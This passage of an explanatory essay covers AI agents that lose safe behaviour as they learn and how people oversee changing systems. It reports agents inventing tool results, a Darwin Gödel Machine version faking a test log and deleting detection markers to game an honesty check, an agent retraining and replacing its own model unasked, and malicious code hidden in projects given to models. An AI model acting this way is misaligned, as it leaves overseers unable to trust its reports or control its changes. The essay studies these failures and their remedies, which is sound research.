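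The models' stated reasons are consistent with this. In the shooting case, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote that its task was to reach a rating of 90, and that sending people to the emergency room had a 1 percent success rate. In real use, such ratings would also be biased because patients who die after bad advice cannot rate it. User approval is also a risky signal for ordinary chatbots, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a GPT-4o update flattered users.

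Ratings can't explain why the coding agent stopped refusing, because its notes were about fixing software. One possible reason is that safety training is shallow. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites earlier findings that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so the model learns to open with a refusal. A model that has just read several pages about completing coding tasks successfully may be more likely to open with code instead, and once it starts, it tends to continue. Shao and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that agents rely too heavily on past experience without checking whether it applies. Neither explanation has direct experimental support in their study.

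### New tools and new workflows

Some agents write small programs, called tools, and save them for later. Shao and colleagues tested agents built on eight language models on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool. The second was similar but needed more care. On average, the agents handled 65.5 percent of the second tasks unsafely, with a range of 56 to 76 percent across the models.

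In about half of these failures, the tool itself had a security flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required. In another example, an agent built a tool that made two folders identical, which was what the user wanted for a test system. Somebody who inspected the tool at that point would have found nothing wrong. When later asked to update one settings file on a live system, the agent chose the same tool, which would have deleted every other settings file in the folder.

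Agents can also take tools from the internet. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 27 of the 371, and two models refused only one each. But the models had been told to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference, so the result is better evidence of how little they checked without a reminder than of what they could detect.

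Shao and colleagues produced the workflow with AFlow, a program that searches for the arrangement of steps that scores best on a set of tasks. They started with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of search on harmless coding problems, the best workflow had the model write three answers and then choose among them. Accuracy on the coding problems rose from 81.6 to 93.3 percent. The refusal rate on malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

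Simple arithmetic may explain most of this. Suppose that each of the three attempts has a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and that the selection step prefers any answer with code to a refusal. The system then refuses only if all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8 percent, close to the 5.6 percent that Shao and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, because three attempts at the same request are not really independent. But the calculation shows how a system can become far less safe even though the model is the same and each step looks harmless. In one example, all three answers contained code for sending spam, but two of them only pretended to take orders from the attacker's server. The selection step picked the one that did try to fetch its orders from the server because it followed the instructions most completely.

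### How much the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. They gave the retrained model further safety training on 1,000 examples. They told the coding agent to treat its notes as reference material and make its own decision. In the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to avoid unsafe answers. The table shows how much of the lost safety each remedy restored.

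| What changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B) | Safe answers, HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The 72 percent is a modest gain, because the remedy recovered 13 of only 18 answers lost out of 400. In the customer cases, the reminder about memory lowered the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 71.8 to 51.4 percent, but the rate was zero when the memory was empty. The reminder did not reduce performance, as the coding agent still solved 60 percent of its software problems.

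The remedy for tools from the internet worked best. When Shao and colleagues told the models to assess whether a project was safe and to refuse if it wasn't, the most cautious model's refusals rose from 7.28 to 69 percent, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose from 2.7 to 68.5 percent. Both models still did not refuse nearly a third of the malicious projects. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues proposed scanning each new tool and checking it again at each reuse, but they didn't test this.

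Somebody also had to find the weak step before adding a safety instruction to the workflow. AFlow had created that step during its search, so its designers could not have known in advance where to put the instruction.

### How far to trust these results

The clearest results come from training that changed the models' weights. The models answered the same questions in the same format before and after training, so the training is the only plausible cause of the difference. These results are limited, though, because most of the models were small, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and were released in 2024.

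The drop from 99.4 to 54.4 percent is harder to interpret, because the notes changed three things at once. They made the model's input much longer, they contained particular lessons, and they came with an instruction to use past successes to help complete the current task. Any of these could make a model less likely to refuse. A better comparison would give a second copy of the agent the same instruction and an equal length of unrelated text. If that copy also stopped refusing, the main cause would be the longer text or the instruction, not what the agent had learned. The danger would be much the same, but the people responsible for the agent could address it by shortening the notes instead of checking their content.

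A similar drop occurred with another model and another kind of memory. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate for the malicious requests fell from 46.3 percent to 11.9 percent when it used the memory of a system called AgentNet. The drop is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model or one set of notes, but the comparison was again with an agent that had no memory.

In the 40 customer cases, the researchers wrote the memories themselves and made them extremely one-sided. These cases show that a model will often follow misleading evidence about what works, but not that agents in ordinary use collect evidence this misleading. The run of 100 conversations is more relevant to that question because the agent gathered its own experience, but it involved only one model, simulated customers and ten test requests. It is also unclear how those customers gave their ratings, because the rating instructions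 in the paper's appendix concern a salesperson who lies about a drone and don't mention refunds.

Automated grading seems to be a smaller problem. Language models judged most of the answers, and in the customer cases Gemini-2.5-Pro graded its own answers as well as the other models'. Human safety experts checked one full run, and for each model their count of unsafe answers out of 40 was within two of the automated count. In the tool experiment, they checked the results for two models and also agreed well with the automated judge.

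All the models date from 2025 or earlier and are several generations behind the strongest ones of late 2026. GPT-5, the newest of the seven models in the customer-service cases, behaved unsafely least often, which may be a sign of progress. But it still failed in eight of the ten cases, so improvements in models had not solved the problem by then. The experiments show that an agent can lose safe behaviour through ordinary learning, without an attacker, but not how often this happens in real use.

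### An agent that faked its test results

Shao and colleagues also checked whether memory makes an agent more likely to invent results. They gave two models 30 tasks that required tools, and made sure that none of the tools worked. Qwen3-Coder made up a result in 19 tasks without memory and in 22 with a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans. GPT-4.1 went from 18 to 21. Three extra cases per model is weak evidence, but invented tool output is particularly harmful in an agent that relies on such output to decide how to change itself.

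The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name, is a coding agent that edits its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change would help before making it, and this system uses tests instead. In each round it picks a version of itself from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, and has that version modify its own code to fix a weakness. It then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The language model stays frozen, so only the software around it changes.

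After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 percent of the problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files and started to produce several solutions and choose among them.

Some versions claimed to have used tools they had never run. In one case, an agent wrote a fake log of its code passing a set of tests. The log became part of the text the model was working from, so the agent carried on as if the tests had been run.

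The researchers then made honest tool use the goal. They added markers to the record of each real tool call so that a checking program could spot invented calls, and rewarded versions that had fewer of them. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to, which left the checking program with nothing to detect. The agent had raised the score without fixing the fault, much as Composer did when it asked questions instead of making risky edits.

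The researchers caught this because the archive stored every version and its parent, so they could compare the two and see that the new version had deleted the code that wrote the markers. From the score alone, they would have concluded that the problem was solved. The comparison worked because the agent had changed ordinary program code, which people can read. If it had learned the same trick by changing its weights, comparing the two versions would have shown only millions of slightly different numbers.

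*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which a coding agent given an ordinary maintenance task retrained and replaced the model it ran on, without any instruction to do so.

### Why training on one thing damages another

The catastrophic forgetting that makes companies wary of updating deployed models can affect safe behaviour as well as skills. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v. It refuses harmful requests correctly when u = 1 and writes good code when u + v = 3. After safety training, u = 1 and v = 0, so the model refuses harmful requests correctly but writes bad code.

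Now people train it on code alone. The error is (u + v − 3)², and both weights affect it equally, so training raises both by the same amount and stops at u = 2 and v = 1. The code is perfect, but the refusals are worse because u has moved away from 1. The coding data contained nothing harmful, but it also contained nothing that would keep u at 1.

If training had changed only v, the model would have ended at u = 1 and v = 2, with perfect code and intact refusals. Real networks have billions of weights, so there are often many ways to learn a new task, and some of them do little damage to the old ones. Nothing in ordinary training favours those. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that even brief training can weaken safeguards in models that adjust their weights while answering a question.

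### Methods that keep more of the safe behaviour

Guo and colleagues looked for the equivalent of changing only v. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, on medicine, then law, then programming. Their safety score averages how well the model refuses harmful requests, tells the truth and avoids bias. With ordinary training, the score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 over the three subjects.

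Their method, SafeAnchor, first uses 500 examples of good behaviour to estimate which combinations of weights matter most for safety. During training, it removes most or all of the part of each update that would change those combinations. If g is the update that the new task calls for and Π picks out the part that affects safety, the strictest version applies

g − Πg

In the two-weight example, Πg is the change to u, so only the change to v is left. After each subject, the system also measures how often the model refuses 200 harmful requests. If the rate has dropped by more than 5 percent of its original value, the system briefly retrains the model on safety examples. Over 15 rounds of training, this retraining was needed only three times.

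With SafeAnchor, the safety score after all three subjects was 85.2. The average score on the new subjects was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary training. A simpler approach, mixing 10 percent safety examples into the training data, left the safety score at only 64.8. On another small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 with ordinary training and to 82.6 with SafeAnchor.

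The absolute scores may not be comparable between studies, so the gap between methods within one study is more informative. A starting average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74 percent, even if the other two parts were perfect. Newer models in another 2026 study scored between 38 and 50 percent on the same truthfulness test after training, but the two teams may have scored the test differently.

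In the other study, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed which examples the model learns from, without changing how it updates. For each example, they calculated the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly training on that example would change the model's weights. Examples with very large gradients damaged safety the most. Many of these called for a one-word answer where the model would normally have written at length. Bach and colleagues suspect that such examples make the model behave more as it did before safety training, though their evidence for this explanation is modest.

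Their method discards these examples and trains on the 20 percent whose gradients are closest to the middle of the range. They tested it on three models, training each in four successive stages on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the attack success rate, averaged over the four stages, from 36.7 to 10.2 percent for Qwen2.5, from 44.2 to 18.3 percent for Llama 3.1, and from 16.6 to 6 percent for Qwen3.

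Training on less data can't explain this. When Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on a random 20 percent of the examples, attacks on it still succeeded 31.1 percent of the time. Capping the size of every update gave a similar rate, 31.2 percent, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the size of the updates.

Selecting examples often helped the models keep their skills as well. When Qwen3 learned to answer medical questions, its mathematics score fell by 32.5 percentage points under ordinary training, but by only 2.5 with selected examples. Methods designed to protect skills don't always protect safety, however. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known technique, slows down changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It helped Qwen2.5, but on a broader set of attacks against Llama 3.1, the success rate was 31 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for ordinary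 training and 5 percent for selected examples.

These results are good evidence that learning need not destroy safe behaviour, but some of the loss remains. Bach and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 2.1 percent for Qwen2.5 before any of this training, so 10.2 percent is still about five times as high. Choosing examples increased computation by 51 percent, and the safest choice, examples with the smallest gradients, made the models 0.8 to 1.9 points worse at the new tasks.

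In both studies, people chose the subjects and supplied the training data, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. An agent that learns during use would have to apply such a method to whatever experience it gets, including experience that someone has planted. Both methods also apply only to training. They would not have helped the coding agent that stopped refusing after it read its own notes, because it had received no new training.

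## Can people keep an accurate picture of a system that keeps changing?

An update can make a system more accurate and still lead to more mistakes, because its users have learned where the old version goes wrong. A radiologist who has worked with a model for a year may know which scans it misreads and check those herself. If an update moves the errors to other scans, she may see no sign of the change on her screen. People who run fixed automation can lose their skills through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned, but what they have learned about the machine stays true until the next release.

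People's picture of an AI system comes largely from experience, and they apply it beyond the cases that produced it. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), someone who sees a system fail at one task may be more sceptical of it in later tasks, while someone who sees it succeed may expect more of it even when the next task is quite different. People's habits can also persist after the system changes. *Rel-A.I* (2024) describes two earlier studies of systems that expressed too much confidence in their answers. People kept misjudging when to rely on such a system even after its confidence matched its accuracy.

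### A better model and a worse team

Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic model work through 1,000 cases. The model gets 100 wrong, all of one type that the doctor has learned to recognise. She decides those 100 cases alone and gets 80 right. She accepts the model's answers on the other 900, so together they make 20 errors.

An update then corrects 70 of the model's 100 errors but introduces 40 new ones among the cases it used to get right. The model now makes 70 errors, so its accuracy rises from 90 to 93 percent. If the doctor keeps her old habits, she still makes 20 errors on the cases she decides alone and also accepts the 40 new wrong answers, so the team's errors triple from 20 to 60. The 70 corrections don't help because she doesn't use the model's answers on those cases.

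Whether the team ever benefits depends on what she learns about the new version. The table uses an assumed accuracy of 80 percent for any group of cases she decides alone.

| What the doctor has learned about the new version | Cases she decides alone | Team errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| Which old errors are gone | 30 | 6 + 40 = 46 |
| Where the new errors are | 140 | 28 |
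| Both | 70 | 14 |

Only in the last row does the team do better than it did before the update.

### Experiments on update compatibility

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this effect with an online game. Paid workers sorted objects, such as blue squares, into defective and not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. A worker could instead call up the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted its answer earned, on average,

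0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents

Workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for instance on blue squares. They couldn't learn to do the job without Marvin, because the researchers had assigned the correct labels at random.

At round 75 of the 150-round game, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, in a different way for each of three groups. For one group, Marvin's errors kept the same pattern. For another, they were limited to part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares. For the third, Marvin began making errors on objects it had previously got right. Workers in this third group scored lower than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80 percent. The other two updates, which introduced no new errors, raised scores.

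Scores settled again once the workers had learned the new pattern, so the disruption was temporary. But a system that updates often may not leave enough time to learn each version. If a doctor needs 200 cases to learn a new version's weaknesses, sees 20 cases a day, and gets an update every ten working days, she finishes learning each version just as it is replaced. The workers also found out immediately whether each decision was right, whereas a doctor may wait weeks and sometimes never finds out.

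Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. In the doctor's example, the new model is right on 860 of the 900 cases the old model got right, so the score is about 0.96, but the team's errors still tripled.

Ordinary retraining can produce much lower scores. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict which convicts would reoffend, which borrowers would default and which patients would die in hospital, using 200 examples for the old versions and 5,000 for the new ones. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The new version that scored 0.40 was wrong on 60 percent of the cases that the old one had got right, although it ranked patients by risk better overall. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a far bigger change than most routine updates,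 which would probably score higher.

Developers can raise the score by changing what training penalises. Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

L_c = L + λ·D

D is the same loss, counted only on examples that the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 1, a mistake on one of those examples counts double. In their tests, this penalty prevented some new errors while reducing accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility could make the new version less accurate.

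### Do people notice an update?

In the game, workers who lost money had a clear sign that something had changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people notice a new model without such a sign. The researchers asked 252 people to identify soldiers in portraits from the American Civil War, using search results from one of two facial recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. Each person did eight searches, and the researchers picked the model at random each time. From the second search on, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search.

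Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57 percent of the cases where the model had changed and in 62 percent of those where it hadn't. Yet the old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one only 20, and participants saw the counts for both searches side by side. Most searches involved different photographs, so participants could easily have attributed a difference to the photograph. Doctors have the same difficulty because they rarely see the same case before and after an update.

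The new, better model also helped people only a little. When the results included correct matches, people found 63 percent of them with the new model and 56 percent with the old one. They accepted wrong matches about as often with both.

People who know about an update may still not understand it. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues let ten regular users of a photo-identification website switch between the two models for two weeks. The users knew which model was which but developed conflicting theories about how they worked. One felt that the old model was slower, although both took equally long. Another speculated that the new one could read text in the photographs.

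*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) found that one way of showing people an update helped them judge it. In the study, 280 people corrected the moves of an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava in a simple game. After each of five rounds, the system proposed a new version of the agent based on the corrections, and most participants could accept or reject it. The researchers had told them that an update might make the agent worse.

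The group that watched the old and new versions play on the board where they had just corrected the agent recognised only 42 percent of the updates that made it worse overall. The group that watched both versions on the board where the versions' scores differed most recognised 72.7 percent. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and the first group gave higher ratings for how well they could see the effect of their own corrections, so feeling well informed was a poor guide to judging the update correctly.

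To find the most revealing board, the researchers had to know how many points each version would score, which is easy in a game. Scoring a diagnostic model this way requires knowing the correct diagnoses, but developers can find the cases on which two versions disagree without knowing which is right. In the doctor's example, there are at least 110 such cases, the 70 corrections and the 40 new errors. A specialist who reviews those 110 cases will see all 40 new errors, compared with about four in 110 cases picked at random.

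### Update opacity

Even when experts find that two versions of a model give different outputs for the same input, they may be unable to explain why by inspecting the model. Hatherley (2025) calls this update opacity in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. For example, a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and gets one diagnosis. After an update, she enters identical symptoms for another patient and gets a different one. The new version may have improved, or it may have acquired a fault.

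A doctor can work well with a model she doesn't understand if she knows from experience when to trust it. An update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley points out that the usual tools for explaining a model's answers don't help, because they describe only the current version.

One objection is that human experts and clinical guidelines also change, often without explanation. Hatherley replies that such changes can cause trouble too. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, frequent and unexplained changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But a human expert can answer questions about a change of mind, is less likely to change views dramatically because of a little new information, and affects fewer decisions. A language model can also answer such questions, but it may make up a reason why an earlier version answered differently.

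None of Hatherley's remedies is complete. Developers could aim for high compatibility, but measuring it requires knowing the right answers, and medicine has no universally agreed definition of sepsis or test for it. They could describe each change in an "update card", but this is hardly practical for a system that changes every other day, let alone every five hours, as Composer did. Hatherley concludes that models simple enough for people to understand may often be best for high-stakes work. The bank's threshold is an extreme example of a simple model, since anyone can see that it went from 5,000 to 3,500 euros. Simpler models may be less accurate, though researchers dispute how often.

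### Telling people only about the changes that matter

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that users need to know enough about updates to decide how far to rely on the system, but don't need a complete explanation of every one. Users may lack this information for three reasons. It may not exist, because nobody recorded what changed. It may exist but be out of reach, for instance in a technical document that a clinician has no time to open during an emergency. Or it may reach them in a form they can't use, as when a loan officer is told that overnight retraining shifted a network's weights.

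Telling users about every update would overload them, and telling them nothing would leave them relying on outdated knowledge. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a threshold. Developers choose a set of measurements, such as accuracy and robustness, and write m(t) for their values at time t. They inform users of an update when

Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > threshold

where t₀ is the time of deployment and Δ is a measure of distance, for instance the sum of the differences between the two sets of values. The rule covers changes small enough for the system to keep its approval, while larger ones fall under legal tests such as the EU's.

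Their example is a system that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After eight months of use, new scanner software changes the images slightly, and the provider retrains the model. Its overall performance improves a little, but it now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients. Under the proposal, a banner on the doctors' screen would tell them that recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed. Doctors could open a comparison with one tap, and auditors would get a detailed log.

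The proposal depends heavily on what developers measure. In the diagnostic example, overall accuracy changes by only 0.03. If developers measure each type of case separately, accuracy on the difficult type rises from 0 to 0.70 and accuracy on the rest falls from 1 to about 0.956. The distance is then 0.744, almost all due to the improvement. If the update had introduced the 40 errors without correcting any, the distance would be only 0.044. Under a threshold of 0.05, this update would not trigger a notice, although the team's errors would still triple. Ferrario and Hatherley let developers give deteriorations more weight, which would help here.

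Comparing every version only with the one first deployed can also miss changes between successive versions. Two successive versions can both be within the threshold of the original yet differ from each other by almost twice that much, so a doctor used to one gets no warning about the next. Developers could catch these changes by also comparing each version with the one before. Ferrario and Hatherley leave to future work the question of whether such notices improve how people use a system.

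### Copies that grow apart

Copies of a system can also diverge. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2022) calls this synchronic variation, and calls change over time diachronic evolution. If two hospitals install the same model and each copy learns from its own patients, the copies may eventually give different diagnoses for identical symptoms. A doctor who works at both hospitals then has to keep track of how each copy behaves, even though they look like the same product.

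Hatherley and Sparrow argue that regulators would have to monitor each copy separately. Weekly updates at 50 hospitals would produce 2,600 versions a year. They add that having more copies makes it more likely that one will go badly wrong.

Divergence does have one advantage. Suppose that a model has a 1 percent chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If 50 hospitals run identical copies, there is a 1 percent chance that all 50 have the fault at once, much as both of Ariane 5's inertial units did. If the copies develop faults independently, the chance that at least one hospital has a fault is

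1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The expected number of affected hospitals is the same in both cases, at 0.5 a year. Divergence replaces rare failures that affect every hospital at once with frequent failures that each affect one hospital. These harm fewer people at a time but may be harder to spot, and a repair that works in one hospital may not work in another.

Developers can prevent copies of a system from diverging by using federated learning, in which the copies learn jointly while each hospital keeps its own data. Hospitals then need suitable computers and standardised data. Medical implants would have to send out what they have learned and accept changes from outside, which exposes patients to hacking and loss of privacy. Federated learning can also remove much of the local tuning that makes adaptive systems attractive, so some groups of patients may get worse care.

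### Who answers for what a system has learned?

Traditionally, people hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this doesn't work for machines that learn, because their makers and operators can't, even in principle, predict what the machines will do later. He thought it unfair to hold people responsible for what they can't predict. He also considered it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concluded that society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his argument as also being about control, since it is less reasonable to hold people responsible for a technology the less they can control it or intervene in it.

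One reply is that people still choose the update rule and decide whether to let it run. Whoever chose the bank's rule, which ignored honest customers, could have foreseen that it would stop too many of them, even though nobody there chose the threshold of 3,500 euros. Microsoft couldn't have predicted Tay's individual posts, but it decided to let the chatbot learn from strangers. Similarly, a person who lets a dog run loose is answerable for a bite even if they didn't know whom it would bite.

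This reply works well for the duty to explain what happened, repair the harm and compensate the victims, but less well for blame. If developers took every reasonable precaution and nobody could have foreseen the harm, it may be unfair to blame them, even if they still have to pay for it.

Several parties usually share the decisions, which creates a practical difficulty. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine that four days after the stroke system's update, a junior doctor keeps a patient under observation who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system never left its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the system. Neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. If the provider had to send a notice and the hospital had to acknowledge it, it would be clear who had failed to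 pass on the information. If the provider had judged the change too small to mention, it would have to answer for that judgement.

An agent that rewrites its own update rule stretches the reply further, because the relevant human decision may lie many versions back.

### What a change record must contain

To trace the stroke patient's case, an investigator needs a record with at least these entries.

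| Entry | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| The version and site behind each decision, with the input and output | Which copy gave the recommendation |
| A saved copy of every version, including its memory, tools and instructions | Whether the previous version would have answered differently |
| The update rule, and the experience and feedback it processed, in order | What caused the change |
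| Test results for each type of case, and the cases on which the versions disagree | What people could have known beforehand |
| Who approved the update, or which automatic check did, and why | Who is answerable for it |
| Who received notice of the change, and when | Whether the user could have allowed for it |

Saved copies are important because repeating the training may not reproduce the same model. Hatherley notes that just changing the order of the training data can produce a substantially different model. Storage is affordable, at least for small models. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving a version every five hours requires roughly 25 terabytes a year. The experience the model learned from is harder to keep, because it may include medical records or private conversations that the organisation has promised to delete.

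The record should also show who introduced each error, who noticed it and who fixed it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) did this for three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The errors concerned the experiments, not changes the agents had made to themselves, but they were similarly hard to attribute to one party. Between 59 and 68 percent of the corrections involved two or more participants. The lead agent introduced 45 to 61 percent of the errors and caught 41 to 48 percent. The person made mistakes too, and once said that the team had not yet collected any data. The lead agent corrected this by checking the files on disk.

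## Can people oversee the changes instead of the behaviour?

A change record shows investigators which version caused harm and why, but only after the harm has happened. To prevent harm without freezing the system, engineers can fix the process of change while letting the behaviour vary. People set limits that hold at every θ, tests that each new θ must pass, and a means of correction that the system can't alter, so nobody has to predict what θ will be in June. The limits on the Space Launch System's adaptive factor are a simple example.

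### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for systems that contain a part nobody can verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to prove correct and bubble sort, which is slow but proven. The fast program works on the list through a verified layer that lets it move items but not add, delete or change them. When it finishes, a quick check confirms that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

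The output is a correctly sorted list whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the fast sorting, so it also holds for a program that rewrites itself every night. The proof covers bubble sort, the layer and the check, which all stay the same.

A sorted list is easy to check, but engineers often can't tell whether a single command to an aircraft's controls is correct. It is easier to check whether a simple controller could still stabilise the aircraft after the command, so Simplex allows any command that passes this test. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

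Engineers have to prove that faults in the complex part of such a design cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part will run in time, and that it will work correctly despite every fault they have allowed for.

### When to switch

A state is safe if the system is within its limits at that moment. It is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Simplex has to switch to the simple controller as soon as the complex controller could make the state unrecoverable before the next check.

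Take a warehouse robot heading for a wall at speed v. The simple controller does nothing but brake, at a rate b. The learning controller can accelerate at a rate of up to a, and the monitor checks the distance d to the wall every Δt seconds. The monitor must switch to braking if

d < vΔt + ½aΔt² + (v + aΔt)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before the next check if it accelerates as hard as it can. The last term is the braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. At 2 metres per second, with b = 2, a = 1 and ten checks a second, the right-hand side is about 1.31 metres. Braking from 2 metres per second takes exactly 1 metre, so the robot is recoverable at 1 metre but the monitor has to act at 1.31. With only one check a second, it would have to act at 4.75 metres, and the learning controller would have much less room to work in.

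This condition does not include the setting θ, so the robot will not hit the wall under any version of the learning controller, including future ones. Each update loosens the general bound on the failure rate, p₀ + d + kε, but does not weaken this guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on testing the learned part. It covers only collisions with the wall, not whether the robot delivers the right box.

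An aircraft has too many variables for such a short formula. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that continually calculates what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. A state counts as recoverable if the calculated path breaks no limit and ends in a condition that the manoeuvre can hold indefinitely. As the margin shrinks, the software gradually mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands.

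They tested it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when the pilot tried to break them. The software was supervising a human pilot rather than a learning controller, but a pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute for one.

### A robot that learned while it walked

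In traditional Simplex, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. That doesn't suit a system meant to learn from its mistakes, so Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to hand control back to the neural controller, and retrained it during use after it had made a potentially unsafe move.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, tried this combination on a real four-legged robot. They summarised the robot's state in a single number, which is 0 when the robot moves exactly as intended and 1 at the edge of the safe range. When the number reaches 0.65, a simpler controller based on physics takes over for ten control steps. The threshold is below 1 because sensing, computing and moving the legs take time. The simpler controller's actions also replace the learning controller's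 in the training data, so the robot learns from them.

The learning controller had trained in a simulator at 0.6 metres per second and now had to make a robot walk on a real floor at 0.35. It learned over 20 runs of 15 seconds each. The robot stayed within its limits on height, speed and direction in all five runs that Cao and colleagues show, including the first, when the controller had hardly begun to adapt. Neither a frozen copy of the controller nor one that kept learning without a fallback could guarantee this. Cao and colleagues turned the fallback off in the twentieth run, and the robot still walked safely.

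In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) later added kicks, sideways pushes, computer faults and sudden loads of about 4 pounds, in three combinations, and the robot coped with all three. These are short indoor demonstrations by the designers, so they show that the method can work on real hardware but not how often it fails.

### When the fallback is wrong

The switching condition leaves out θ but includes b, which depends on the floor. If a wet floor halves the warehouse robot's braking, a monitor that still switches at 1.31 metres acts too late, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.2 metres per second. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to earlier Simplex designs, whose fallback relies on a fixed model of the physics.

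Mao and colleagues tested a design whose fallback updates its model of the physics from the latest sensor readings each time it takes over. In their simulation, a robot walked from flat ground onto rough terrain with unexpected ice. The robot reached the goal with their design, but it fell over with one earlier design and hit an obstacle with another, both of which had fixed fallbacks.

That makes the fallback adaptive too. Its proof holds as long as the model differs from the real physics by no more than a set amount, and another mechanism estimates the difference and compensates when it grows too large. The engineers have replaced an assumption about the ground with a weaker, better one about how wrong the model can be. Somebody still has to check the new assumption, which nobody did with the one about Ariane 5's horizontal velocity.

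In Cai and colleagues' simulation, the robot could reach the goal safely without the learning controller, but it was slower and used more energy. The fallback alone took 59 seconds. With the learning controller in charge and the fallback in reserve, the robot took 45 seconds and used about a quarter less energy.

### Checking each new version

A fallback stops individual actions. For harms that nobody can express as a distance or an altitude, engineers can instead check each new version before it takes effect. A careful update gate has five steps:

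1. Freeze a candidate. Engineers copy the proposed θ′, including any memory, tools and instructions, while the approved version keeps running.
2. Test it for regressions, meaning things that the current version does correctly and the candidate doesn't.
3. Release it to a small share of users.
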